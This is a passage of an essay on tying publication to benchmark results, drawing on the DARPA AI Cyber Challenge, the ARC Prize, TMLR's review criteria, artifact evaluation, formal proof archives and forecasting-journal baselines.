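The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, had a more complicated scoring rule. The contest was for programs that find and repair security flaws in widely used software without human help. Up to seven small businesses could win funding to take part, and everyone else could register at their own expense (DARPA, 2023). A semifinal in 2024 reduced the field from 42 teams to seven, and DARPA (2024) announced $2 million for each of the seven finalists.

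Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, most of them made by hand so that the language models in the competing programs could not have seen them in training. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit with language model providers. Its program then ran for about 143 hours, during which the team could not intervene.

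A program earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, for example by making the software crash, and up to 6 for a repair that kept the software working. It could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a warning from another tool was correct, and up to 7 for linking its findings about the same flaw. A wrong link could lose it up to 7. All answers except links lost value with time, and a last-minute repair earned only 3 points. The organisers also reduced the total for a piece of software if too many answers were wrong. The reduction was negligible when 90% of answers were right, 6% when half were right, and 13% when 40% were right.

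These numbers reflect opinions about what software developers need. A repair was worth three times as much as a proof that the flaw existed, and the accuracy rule affected the result. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won easily with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits came second with 219.4, and Theori third with 210.7. Theori had lost 16.3 points for inaccurate answers, nearly twice the 8.7 points that separated it from Trail of Bits. The accuracy rule therefore cost Theori $1.5 million, the difference between the second prize of $3 million and the third prize of $1.5 million.

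The seven programs together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal they had found 37% and repaired 25%. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%. The programs also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

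The ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best ideas. The programs from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the final, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead after that. Theori's program had been the best at finding flaws in Java software, where the comparison is fairest because nearly all the Java tasks came early. Another team scored only 14.2 points for repairs because of a bug in the code that submitted them.

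Zhang and colleagues also tried basic methods on the same 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. Fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds software semi-random inputs until it fails, found 34 of them. A general-purpose coding agent repaired 33 when the researchers gave it an input that triggered each flaw. They conclude that a program that applied such methods reliably throughout the final would have finished in the top three.

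If a bug in a submission script can ruin a team's rank, journals have good reason not to use rank to decide what to publish, which supports leaving the rating to competitions. But it also weakens that case, because it means the contest measured reliability more than technique. The result is more useful to a company that wants to buy the program than to a researcher deciding which technique to build on.

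The scoring also missed some faults. When Zhang and colleagues had people check the coding agent's repairs, 20 of the 53 that had passed every automatic check were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause.

DARPA required the finalists to release their code, and four of the seven did so on the day of the results. The agency also added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built the technology into software used in critical infrastructure. According to Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community*, Team Atlanta has since worked with the Linux Foundation on a project to make such programs usable outside the contest. The programs need that work because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the finalists designed them for large cloud budgets, which the volunteers who maintain open-source software do not have.

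### Paying for papers that do not win

The ARC Prize pays separately for high scores and for good papers. It uses ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. In the first two versions, a program is given a few pairs of small coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The third version consists of simple games whose rules the program must discover by playing.

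ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* divides the tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone can practise on the public tasks. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which run on their makers' servers, so the foundation behind the prize has to send the tasks to those companies. It makes them agree not to keep the tasks but admits that some may leak over time. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. By the rule of thumb in Sculley and colleagues' paper, the semi-private set counts as leaked after its first use. Only a few trusted parties can see the private set, which the foundation uses to rank entrants in the prize contest.

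Outside the contest, the foundation verifies a few open-source programs that report exceptional results. Its staff read the code to make sure it does not record the tasks or contact unknown services. They then run it on the semi-private set, for at most 12 hours and $10,000, and compare the result with the program's score on the public tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, the two scores must be within 3 percentage points. A program that scored 40% on the public tasks and 30% on the semi-private ones would not get a verified score, since the gap suggests overfitting. The allowance is 10 points on the first version and 15 on the third, where the sets differ more in difficulty.

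The foundation does not test everyone because, it says, it lacks the money and staff, and each test exposes the hidden tasks a little more. It considers commercial models only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that paying customers push such companies to make models that are good at more than one benchmark. Everyone else can post results on an unverified leaderboard. A journal that required a passing score could not limit testing this way without rejecting papers whose programs it had never tested.

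The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, and the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks was 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report. The winning team received $25,000. The first prize for a paper, $50,000, went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, whom ARC Prize does not list among the five top-scoring entrants. Her paper describes a model that improves its answer in repeated steps. The model has seven million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, whereas even small language models have billions. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. A journal that required a state-of-the-art score on ARC-AGI-2 would have rejected a paper that the benchmark's organisers thought the best of 90.

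The rules for 2026 make the separation explicit. ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* offers $450,000 and requires each paper to come with a working contest entry, which "need not achieve a high score." This is close to the mildest gate, which requires only that the program run. The foundation has also moved money from scores to explanations. In March 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered $500,000 for top scores. By June, ARC Prize was offering $275,000 for top scores and another $275,000 for the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria. The judges face the same difficulty as journal referees, but they have a score and working code to consult.

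Many academic contests pay nothing and publish papers from nearly every team. NIST has organised the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) since the early 1990s. It gives each group the same documents and search queries, then scores the results their programs return. The groups describe their systems in the conference proceedings, whatever their scores. SemEval, a yearly set of tasks on the meaning of language, also invites every team to write a paper about its system. Reviewers check that the paper is clear and complete, and they don't reject it for a low rank. In 2005, DARPA also published a technical paper from every team it considered for the desert race.

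If ten groups try a method and nine do badly with it, a reader of the TREC proceedings can find all ten results. A journal that required a high benchmark score would publish only the one success, and its readers would think the method better than it is. The drawback of publishing the weak results too is a large number of papers about mediocre systems, which someone still has to review and few people will read.

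A breast cancer challenge and SV-COMP, a yearly contest for programs that check software, have both linked publication to their results, in different ways. If journals came to expect a top-three finish, that would become a requirement for publication, and a stricter one than most.

Relying on contests also assumes that a suitable contest exists. *Academic Competitions*, by Escalante and Kruchinina, lists 25 contests at NeurIPS in 2022. The conference had received more than 9,000 papers the year before, and most of those papers cannot have had a contest that fitted them.

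Deadlines may shut out slow ideas as well. Sculley and colleagues answer that when they combine the entries to a Kaggle contest, the result is hardly better than the winning entry, which suggests that the entrants had already extracted nearly everything the data could offer. But this evidence covers only the methods people tried. The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010, and the neural network that transformed image recognition arrived in the third edition, so the organisers would have missed it if they had held the contest only once.

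### What a funder gets for a prize

Crawford and Wulkan (2021), in *Federal Prize Competitions*, found 814 contests that US government agencies ran between 2010 and 2020. The prizes totaled about $243 million, or around 0.02% of federal spending on research and development. Crawford and Wulkan recommend more contests in AI, mainly because the sponsor generally pays only for success. If nobody succeeds, as in DARPA's 2004 desert race for driverless vehicles, the sponsor keeps the prize money. The sponsor can therefore set a goal that would be too risky for an ordinary grant. Contests can also attract people who would never apply for a grant.

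Running the contest still costs money. In addition to the $2 million prize, DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 race, including site visits, tracking equipment, 30 pickup trucks and surveys of desert wildlife. A sponsor that budgets only for the prize could underestimate the total cost by a factor of about five.

The entrants bear most of the risk. If $N$ equally good teams compete for a prize $P$ and each spends $c$, the average team gains

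$$\frac{P}{N} - c.$$

The 2005 prize averaged about $10,000 for each of the 195 teams that applied, or $87,000 for each of the 23 finalists, and the Stanford team had about 50 members. Teams could not charge their expenses to a government contract, so they must have wanted publicity, experience or fun as well as the money. DARPA estimated that the semifinal teams had more than 1,000 members, who gave up much of their own time. If each gave one month, they contributed over 80 years of work in total.

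A prize is a bargain for whoever offers it, but many teams do the same work and only one is paid. Prizes also favour people with backers. Stanford's included Volkswagen and a venture capital firm. A researcher with a good idea and no backer might have done better with a grant, which pays for the work before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

DARPA took back some of the risk in the AI Cyber Challenge. Each of the seven finalists, including the team that came last with 9.6 points, had won $2 million before the final began. DARPA paid $14 million for reaching the final and $8.5 million for doing well in it, so the contest resembled a grant paid in stages, with a test between payments. Other agencies have made part of a prize depend on what the winners do afterwards. The Environmental Protection Agency paid the winners of an air-quality contest half of their $40,000 at the start and the rest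 a year later, once they had put their plans into practice.

The prize may be a small part of what a winner earns. In 2016 a program called Mayhem won the $2 million first prize in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, an earlier contest for programs that defend computers. The Department of Defense later awarded contracts of $8 million and $45 million to develop and deploy it. A funder that wants to buy the result can use the contest as a trial before a much larger purchase.

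Crawford and Wulkan do not think prizes can replace steady funding for basic research. They think contests work best when the sponsor can define the problem, publish clear rules and tell who has won. A desert race meets these conditions because anyone can see which vehicle crosses the line first. It is much harder to score whether people can trust an AI system or understand its decisions. For subjects like these, they suggest contests for written proposals, which experts would have to judge.

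## The case for judging the claims and not the score

Another alternative to a benchmark requirement is to have reviewers accept a paper if its evidence supports its claims. The program then has to work as the authors describe, but it does not have to outperform anything.

On the delivery benchmark, the repaired Courier's routes average 41 kilometres, compared with 47 for the simple nearest-address rule and 39 for the best published program. If Courier's authors write that it is the best route planner available, reviewers should make them remove the claim because it is false. If they write that its routes are about 13% shorter than the simple rule's and that it finds each one in a second on a phone, reviewers should check those two claims. Even a paper on the faulty version, which dropped an address when two shared a building, could be acceptable if the authors reported the fault.

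### A journal that works this way

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) judges submissions by their claims. According to its *Acceptance Criteria*, the most important question for reviewers is "Are the claims made in the submission supported by accurate and convincing evidence?" When reviewers find a gap between claims and evidence, they often ask for more experiments, but the authors may choose to claim less instead.

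Reviewers must also decide whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings, and whether the paper explains them clearly. Reviewers who are unsure about interest should assume it exists. The criteria forbid rejecting a paper because it "isn't achieving a new state-of-the-art on some benchmark," or because its method is not new enough. A class report that reruns a published experiment and draws no wider lesson can still be rejected for lack of interest, but a systematic study of when a published method stops working should pass. Under the criteria, a paper produced by AI with little human involvement is unlikely to pass, at least with current systems.

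TMLR leaves judgments of importance to certifications, which are labels such as "Featured" and "Outstanding." Its sister publication, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, makes importance a condition of acceptance. Under JMLR's reviewer guide, reviewers assess whether a paper is a significant contribution and how it advances understanding. They can do both without requiring a winning score, so a journal can be selective without making papers pass a benchmark.

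### Races that explain nothing

The best-known argument against judging programs by their rank comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) compared most experiments on search algorithms to track meets. A researcher races a new algorithm against known ones, perhaps on a standard set of problems. If it wins, the researcher submits a paper, and if it loses, the work counts as a failure.

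Hooker's main complaint is that a race between programs shows which is faster but not why. Entrants put every technique they can into their programs, so two programs differ in many ways and nobody can tell which difference mattered. A commercial rival may keep some of its techniques secret. Researchers learn most from the small trials they run while designing an algorithm, but they run those trials informally and seldom publish them.

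Races also reward tuning, which means adjusting a program's settings until it does well on the test problems. Hooker found no rule for how much tuning is fair, or for how much effort an author should put into tuning a competitor's program. Authors spend weeks making their code faster when they could be running more experiments. New ideas also have to compete with programs that engineers have refined for decades. Interior point methods, for example, are a family of techniques for finding the best plan under fixed constraints. Hooker cites a suggestion that researchers might have dropped them as unpromising if they had appeared a couple of years later, after the older methods had improved.

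He proposed controlled experiments instead. The researcher forms a hypothesis about which feature makes an algorithm do well, then changes only that feature. Suppose Courier's developers think it does well because it groups neighbouring addresses before planning the route. They make a second version without the grouping step and generate 100 maps with scattered addresses and 100 with clustered ones. The invented results below are average route lengths in kilometres.

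| Maps | Without grouping | With grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered addresses | 45.2 | 45.1 |
| Clustered addresses | 41.8 | 36.9 |

Over all 200 maps, grouping cuts the average from 43.5 to 41.0 kilometres. The table shows that almost all of the gain comes from clustered maps, so a company that delivers to scattered farms can skip the step. Someone working on the program that averages 39 kilometres could try adding grouping for towns. A leaderboard would have shown only that Courier was two kilometres behind.

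A fuller version, called a factorial design, tests every combination of several features. If feature $i$ has $m_i$ settings, the researcher needs a set of problems for each of

$$m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_n$$

combinations. Three features with two settings each require eight sets. This shows whether one feature matters when the others stay fixed, and whether two of them interact.

Hooker's own example concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every formula in a list true. One common method picks a variable, tries it as true and as false, simplifies the formulas each time and repeats. The attempts form a tree, and a good rule for picking the next variable keeps the tree small. Take these four formulas:

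- $x_1$ or $x_2$
- $x_1$ or not $x_2$
- not $x_1$ or $x_2$
- not $x_1$ or not $x_2$

If $x_1$ is true, the last two formulas require $x_2$ to be both true and false. If $x_1$ is false, the first two do the same. The program has therefore shown, after trying only one variable, that no solution exists.

Hooker and a colleague tested two explanations of why some picking rules work better than others. The first was that good rules choose the branch most likely to contain a solution, and the second was that they simplify the remaining formulas as much as possible. Hooker and his colleague modeled both explanations mathematically, used the models to predict which rules would do best, and compared the predictions with experiments. The results refuted the first explanation and were consistent with the second.

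The study tested the rules in deliberately plain programs so that other techniques would not hide their effect. This made its best times slower than some already published. Hooker says that by the usual standards the study contributed nothing. It would have failed a benchmark that required state-of-the-art speed, but passed one that required only correct answers. His argument is therefore much stronger against severe thresholds than against mild ones.

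Hooker also recommends measuring whatever the explanation predicts, which here is the number of branches in the tree. That number doesn't depend on the computer's speed or the programmer's skill. Buyers still care how long a program takes to run, and Hooker accepts benchmarks for finished products. He thinks journals have confused research with development by expecting every paper to produce a faster program as well as new knowledge. He wants them to publish studies of algorithms that fail miserably, if the failure teaches something. Requiring a paper to teach something is stricter than TMLR's rule in one respect, since a paper could support all its claims without explaining anything.

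His paper makes an argument and works through one example, but it does not measure how often competitions mislead people. DARPA also required both a competition and an explanation in the speech evaluations, so one does not rule out the other.

### Records without lessons

Some computational linguists now complain of "SOTA-chasing," or papers that report a record score and contribute little else of lasting value. They do not object to evaluation, and one of their good examples comes from TREC, the text retrieval contest. The overview of a TREC web search task grouped the entries by method. Large pretrained language models did best, followed by other neural networks and then traditional methods, so readers learned which kind of method to work on. TREC also makes entrants promise not to advertise their results.

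Their example of a missed opportunity is a shared task on answering questions about a text. The organisers had 18 collections of questions and used six each for training, development and the final test. The organisers could have tried other divisions to find out when practice on one kind of question helps with another. Instead, the task's web page opens with a leaderboard and congratulations to the winners.

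The same critics blame much of this on reviewing. If software or an overworked editor sends a paper to a reviewer who doesn't know the subject, its authors need an argument that a non-expert will accept, and a record score is ideal. The critics would therefore find reviewers who know the subject. A supporter of a benchmark requirement could agree about the cause but think it more realistic to replace the bad reviewers with a good test than to find thousands of experts.

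### Checking that a program does what the paper reports

People who judge papers by their claims can still accept a required test, as long as it checks those claims. The usual form is artifact evaluation, in which reviewers check that a paper's code runs and that the code and data support its results. The artifact is whatever the authors supply for this purpose, such as a program, its test files and the scripts for the experiments.

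TACAS, a conference on methods for building and checking software, requires artifact evaluation in 2027 for all papers that present or demonstrate a tool. Full-length tool papers must also compare the tool with others on benchmarks, but the tool does not have to outperform them. ETAPS, the group of conferences that includes TACAS, says the evaluation result will count in the decision on a tool paper. For research papers and case studies, the evaluation is voluntary, takes place after acceptance and cannot change the decision.

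Under the rules for the 2024 meeting, authors package the artifact to run on a standard virtual machine, a simulated computer that is the same for every reviewer, and write instructions for someone who knows nothing about the program. Reviewers first quickly check that the artifact starts. If they have technical trouble, the organisers may let them send the authors one set of questions, which the authors may answer once without changing any files. The reviewers then rerun the experiments and compare the results with the paper. TACAS advises authors whose experiments take more than a few hours to provide a smaller, representative set. It can excuse a program that needs a robot or a computer cluster from parts of the check.

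To check Courier, the reviewers might plan a few routes with it to see that it works, then run it on 40 of the 200 maps and compare the route lengths with those the authors reported. Another program's average of 39 kilometres would matter to them only if the paper denied it.

Other conferences in the same field differ in how much weight they give the check. Under SPIN's *Artifact Evaluation* rules for 2026, the symposium will consider a full tool paper only if its artifact earns at least a "Functional" badge. The check is therefore mandatory for these papers, though it has no performance threshold. The Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV), by contrast, does not require an artifact for any category of paper from 2026, and the evaluation results do not affect decisions, according to its *Artifact Evaluation* page.

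CAV also lists things that are hard to check, including licensed software, unusual hardware and language models that run on another company's servers. Authors who use such a model could supply a stored copy of its replies. Reviewers could then confirm the calculations based on those replies, but not that the model would give the same replies again.

A badge can mean less than a reader might think. Under ETAPS rules, a "Functional" artifact must be documented, complete, relevant to the paper's main results and able to run. A "Results Reproduced" badge means that other people have obtained the main results with the authors' materials, and ETAPS advises committees to be careful about awarding this badge after a short check. An "Available" badge means only that the materials are relevant and permanently online, and even an artifact that partly contradicts the paper can earn it.

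*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that an author could submit working code that produces plausible results, while the paper reports numbers from a different, more favourable run. It also cites a study of machine learning papers at four leading security conferences over a decade. Only 40% of the papers came with artifacts, and 44% of those artifacts ran, so about 18% of the papers had working code. The study found no statistically significant improvement after the conferences introduced artifact committees.

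*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites another study of leading security conferences, which found that artifact evaluation does make results easier to reproduce. The two findings may be compatible, since one concerns whether code is available and runs, and the other whether attempts to reproduce the results succeed. Neither is a good test of a compulsory check, because if 60% of the papers in the first study had no artifact, the conferences cannot have required one.

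Careful checking also needs more than a pass or a fail. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) sorts runnable artifacts into five grades, including one for those that match only some of the paper's results and another for those that produce no output. A program that worked for the committee may also fail a year later, when someone installs a newer version of a library it depends on. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found badges on 63 papers, 9.8% of those it examined, and 41.7% of the badged papers from 2024 still had problems with how they recorded versions.

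### Checking after publication

A conference has a few weeks to check an artifact, but other researchers can check it for years afterwards. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification by Journals is Possible* (López-Moreno, Dolores-Cuenca and Kim, 2026) proposes that machine learning journals and conference proceedings give badges for these later checks.

Any student or research group independent of the authors could send the journal a report, with its own public code, a description of its computers and a comparison with the published results. The paper's original reviewers would read the report without rerunning the experiments. If they accepted it, the journal would add a badge to the article with a link to the report. A paper could earn at most one badge for reproduction, which uses the authors' code, and one for replication, which does not. López-Moreno and colleagues chose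 this limit so that people would check neglected papers as well as famous ones and editors would not have to handle unlimited reports.

The International Conference on Software Engineering does something similar. Its *Call for Artifacts Submissions* for 2027 invites researchers who have published at the conference before to apply for a badge if they can submit a peer-reviewed publication that reproduces or replicates the results of their earlier paper.

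The proposal moves most of the work from referees to volunteers, who may not come forward. López-Moreno and colleagues hope to attract them with public credit that employers might notice. They admit that checking a very large experiment may require another rich laboratory, and that students may prefer to check papers from famous institutions. They also report that ReScience C, a journal for replications of published research, produced five issues from 2015 to 2019 and seems to have stopped.

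Failures would be harder to see than successes. The journal would award badges only for complete, successful checks, so a paper without one might be false, too expensive to check, or not interesting enough for anyone to try. Checkers could report a suspicious failure to the journal, which might then investigate. Readers would learn more from a public record of failed attempts, although some failures would be the checker's fault.

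Verification after publication comes too late to decide whether a paper is published, but it could still influence funders, who might give more weight to an applicant's verified papers. A benchmark gate would give funders a result sooner, but that result would show how well the program scores, not whether the applicant's claims are true.

### When a proof checker decides

The Archive of Formal Proofs is a public collection of mathematics and computer science written for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. It is an example of an entry requirement that can test correctness almost perfectly. The Archive held 929 articles by 566 authors, according to *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, a 2025 talk by Eberl, one of its editors.

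Entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs consist of definitions, theorems and proofs written in the language of Isabelle, a program that checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The submission system runs this check before the editors receive the work. The Archive's *Entry Submission* rules ban the command "sorry," which lets an author skip a proof and treat it as finished, so one missing step is enough to keep an entry out, regardless of who wrote it.

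This check is much stronger than a test suite. A typical theorem about a program $f$ has the form

$$\text{for every } x,\ \text{if } P(x) \text{ then } Q(x, f(x)).$$

For a route planner, $P(x)$ could mean that $x$ is a valid list of addresses, and $Q(x, f(x))$ that the planned route visits each of them once. A test suite checks this only for the lists it contains, while a proof covers every valid list. If the planner fails on one list in a hundred, 200 randomly chosen tests will still all pass with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%.

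The proof takes a few steps because it is about the program's rule, not individual lists. Suppose the rule is to always drive to the nearest unvisited address. If no addresses are left, the van can't miss any. Now suppose the rule works whenever $n$ addresses are left. With $n + 1$ left, the van visits one and crosses it off, which leaves $n$, and we assumed the rule works for $n$. It therefore works for one address, then two, and so on for any number. The faulty Courier would fail this proof if its mistake was to cross off both addresses in a shared building after visiting one. The step that says $n$ addresses are left would be false, so Isabelle would reject the proof even if no test map contained a shared building.

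Isabelle cannot check whether the theorem is the one the author claims to have proved. If Courier's authors added the assumption that no two addresses share a building, the faulty program would satisfy the theorem and Isabelle would accept the proof. A careless definition could have the same effect. Rapoport, Christakis and Haller (2018), in *Proof Artifacts*, therefore tell reviewers of computer-checked proofs to confirm that the definitions and theorems match the paper and that nobody has added assumptions. They ask authors to make it possible to do this within a day.

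The archive's editors look for the same thing, which Eberl calls honesty, but they lack the time and expertise to guarantee it. They guarantee that every entry works and will continue to work, but not that it is new or important, or that it takes the best approach. They keep rerunning the collection as Isabelle changes, and anyone whose change breaks an entry must repair it. Eberl says that proofs kept elsewhere soon stop working unless a company or a large research group maintains them. However, a small improvement to Isabelle can break many old entries, and having to repair them may discourage people from making it.

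The editors of the Archive of Formal Proofs do not entirely agree on what acceptance means. Its *About* page says that the archive is organised like a scientific journal and that referees examine submissions, while Eberl describes it as a repository of data. Both descriptions fit an archive where a machine determines whether the proofs are correct and nobody has to show that the results matter.

Most published programs could not pass a gate like this, because the claims made for them are about the world and not about logic. Nobody can prove from the code alone that a program recognizes 95% of spoken words, since that depends on how people speak. Researchers have to test it on recordings, and reviewers have to judge whether the recordings are a fair sample.

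### What supporters of a strict gate reply

A supporter of a strict gate could accept that all these papers are true and still not want to read them. Suppose a journal publishes a working route planner that is no shorter, faster or simpler than existing ones and adds nothing to what we know about them. If 1,000 people each spend 20 minutes finding this out, they lose about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one person's work. Most entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs are not used by any other entry, according to Eberl, although people may still read or learn from them.

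TMLR published more than 908 papers in 2024, up from 550 the year before, and received about 150 submissions a month (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, 2024). Handling them took 2,026 reviewers and 418 editors. The journal's "Featured" and "Outstanding" labels can help readers choose what to read, but people still have to judge importance to award them, just at a later stage.

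The freedom to claim less makes this problem worse. An author whose program loses to every rival can claim only that it runs and returns valid routes, and may have excellent evidence for that. Reviewers can then reject the paper only by answering no to the question about interest, and TMLR tells reviewers who are unsure to answer yes. Hooker would reject the paper for adding nothing to our understanding, but a referee would have to make that decision.

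Referees also have to decide what counts as "convincing" evidence. One may accept a comparison on 200 maps, while another wants maps from three more cities. The NeurIPS committees were also choosing papers for their importance, which may have caused some of the disagreements between them that supporters of a gate will cite. The committees' results therefore don't show how often two sets of TMLR reviewers would disagree.

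Artifact evaluation reduces the reliance on referees when a claim is about what a program does. Someone can rerun Courier and see whether it averages 41 kilometres. Rerunning it doesn't show whether those 200 maps justify a claim about deliveries in general. A benchmark gate doesn't avoid that question either, because the people who set up the gate answer it once, when they choose the maps, even for papers that make no claim about such maps.

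## What happened where publication was tied to test results

A forecasting journal, a medical journal and a software conference have each made publication of some papers depend on a test. They differed in what they tested, who ran the test, where they set the threshold and how much they left to human reviewers.

### The forecasting journal

Rob Hyndman, a statistician at Monash University, edited the *International Journal of Forecasting* from 2005 to 2018. Many of its papers propose new ways to forecast a time series, a sequence of regular measurements such as a shop's monthly sales. In August 2010 Hyndman complained on his blog, *Hyndsight*, that every week he rejected papers whose authors had never tried to show that their new method was better than existing ones. The journal's page for authors, *Submit an article*, still lists the post.

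In June 2018 he described a stricter practice in a post that R-bloggers reprinted as *A forecast ensemble benchmark*. He wrote that every week he received papers on new methods that did no better than even the simplest benchmark (forecasters' term for a baseline), and that these papers "are rejected without review."

The first, milder rule allowed a paper to reach reviewers if it reported a comparison that its method had lost, but the second did not. In an answer on a statistics forum, Kolassa described only the milder rule and acknowledged that people can learn something from a method that loses.

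Hyndman did not publish a count of these rejections. "Every week" implies at least 50 papers a year, and the journal received 585 in 2018. An editor gave SciRev, a website about journals, undated figures for one year, when the journal received 400 manuscripts and rejected 30% of them immediately. The figures probably come from Hyndman's time, because the impact factor given with them (a measure of recent citations) is close to the journal's before 2015. If so, at most 120 papers that year failed on a simple baseline. The true number was probably lower, since Hyndman gave five common reasons for rejecting papers without review in a 2015 post.

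The authors ran the comparisons themselves. The journal asks for code and data so others can replicate the work, but in 2023 its editors were still discussing a reproducibility check for accepted papers, according to the *Editor-in-Chief's report* (2023).

A second, higher bar came from M3, a contest that Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon ran in 1998. It contained 3,003 series from business, economics, finance and demography, each with 14 to 126 measurements. The journal published the results in 2000, and the raw data went online, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*. Researchers kept testing new methods on these series. In November 2017 Hyndman wrote in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that it was difficult to publish a method in the journal unless it was competitive with the original M3 entrants. That wording leaves editors some discretion, so this bar was less rigid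 than the first.

### How the baseline moves the bar

In his June 2018 post, Hyndman also compared four standard methods on the M3 data. For monthly series, the naive method repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. Exponential smoothing averages past values, giving recent ones more weight. An ARIMA model predicts each value from earlier values and forecasting errors. The Theta method, one of the best in the M3 contest, looked complicated until Hyndman and a colleague showed that it amounts to averaging a straight-line trend with a form of exponential smoothing.

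To compare errors on series of different sizes, he divided each error by the amount the series usually changes in a year. Suppose a series has known values $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a season of $m$ measurements, so $m = 12$ for monthly data. If $\hat{y}_{n+h}$ is the forecast for $h$ steps ahead, its scaled error is

$$q_h = \frac{|y_{n+h} - \hat{y}_{n+h}|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}.$$

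If a shop's monthly sales usually differ by 20 crates from the same month a year earlier, a forecast that misses by 15 crates has a scaled error of 0.75.

Hyndman tested each of the four methods alone and every average of two or more of them, 15 options in all. A simple average of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta had the lowest mean scaled error.

| Series | Naive | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing | Theta | Average of the last three |
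|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1.146 | 0.867 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.828 |
| Quarterly | 1.425 | 1.190 | 1.170 | 1.117 | 1.064 |
| Yearly | 3.172 | 2.964 | 2.860 | 2.774 | 2.690 |
| Other | 3.089 | 1.832 | 1.814 | 2.271 | 1.805 |

A method that scores 1.00 on the monthly series has an error 13% smaller than the naive method's. An editor who uses the naive method as the baseline would send a paper on it to reviewers, but an editor who uses any other column would reject the paper. A method that scores 0.85 beats all four standard methods but loses to the average of three of them.

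At the forecasting symposium that month, Srihari Jaganathan had proposed making a simple average of standard methods the usual baseline, and Hyndman called this a good idea. For monthly series, it would lower the error a new method has to beat by 28%, from 1.146 to 0.828. The Theta method itself would fail to beat this baseline. Yet the naive method is very easy to beat, because anyone can run exponential smoothing with free software and get nearly nine-tenths of the average's improvement over it.

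Which baseline is hardest to beat also depends on the type of data and the error measure. On the "other" series, a method that scores 2.0 beats Theta but loses to ARIMA and exponential smoothing. On the monthly series, ARIMA and exponential smoothing have almost the same scaled error, but on a percentage measure ARIMA's average error is 15.03 and exponential smoothing's is 14.14. A method that scored 14.5 on that measure would beat ARIMA but not exponential smoothing, so its author could pass or fail depending on which of these respected methods the editor had in mind.

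Hyndman picked the winning average after seeing how all 15 combinations did on the same forecasts, so it would probably score slightly worse than 0.828 on new series. With 15 candidates and 3,003 series, the effect is likely small, but it would set the bar slightly too high for a newcomer.

### Old data and weak baselines

The M3 bar was flawed from the start because many of the original entrants, as Hyndman noted in 2017, had not described their methods in enough detail for others to replicate them. One of the best entrants, ForecastPro, was a commercial package with a secret algorithm. An author could compare scores with these programs but could not examine their methods to learn why they won.

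The M3 series also suited some methods better than others. In 2006 Sven Crone organised a contest on 111 of the monthly series to attract neural networks. More than 60 algorithms were submitted, and none beat the original M3 entrants. Hyndman blamed the short series in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, since even 126 measurements are too few to fit a good neural network. Four of the five papers that contributed most to the journal's 2022 impact factor were about neural networks, which an editor who relied on the M3 results alone would not have expected. These papers appeared in 2020 and 2021, after Hyndman had left, so they are not evidence that his rule had kept such work out.

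By November 2017, the answers to M3 had been public for 17 years, and Hyndman wrote that its data had been "done to death." He welcomed a new contest, M4, partly because its 100,000 series would replace the M3 data. However, *TempusBench*, a 2025 proposal for testing forecasting programs, names M3 as an example of outdated data that people still use.

New data cannot prevent the unequal tuning that Hooker complained of, because authors run the baselines as well as their own methods. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) describes this problem in papers on large forecasting models that companies train on many series and then apply to new ones. Drawing on a 2024 critique by Christoph Bergmeir, he says that these papers routinely compare the new model with badly tuned or cut-down versions of classical methods and then claim that the new model is better. Even careful-looking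 comparisons may be unreliable. *Position* (2025) reports that, in tests involving more than 3,500 neural networks trained for long-term forecasting, small changes to the setup could overturn claims of a new state of the art.

The M3 scores protected against weak baselines because they were already in print and no author could make them worse. But series that have been public for years are open to overfitting and contamination. To get both fresh data and a fair baseline, an editor needs someone other than the author to run the baseline. Hyndman had done this in 2010 for a tourism forecasting contest he organised with George Athanasopoulos. According to Kolassa, entries had to beat ARIMA models that the organisers could fit automatically. The journal published papers on the best methods in 2011. This arrangement is easier for a contest, where everyone forecasts the same series, than for a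 journal whose authors bring their own.

Passing a test has never guaranteed publication in the journal. In the year to May 2023 it accepted 10.6% of 809 submissions, and the editors rejected more than half without sending them to reviewers. They judged the quality of the work, its novelty and its relevance to the journal. Moudiki (2025) complains in *Just got a paper on conformal prediction REJECTED* that the journal turned down a paper on error margins for forecasts despite evidence from 30,000 series, though the rejection may have been justified.

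### Publication as a prize

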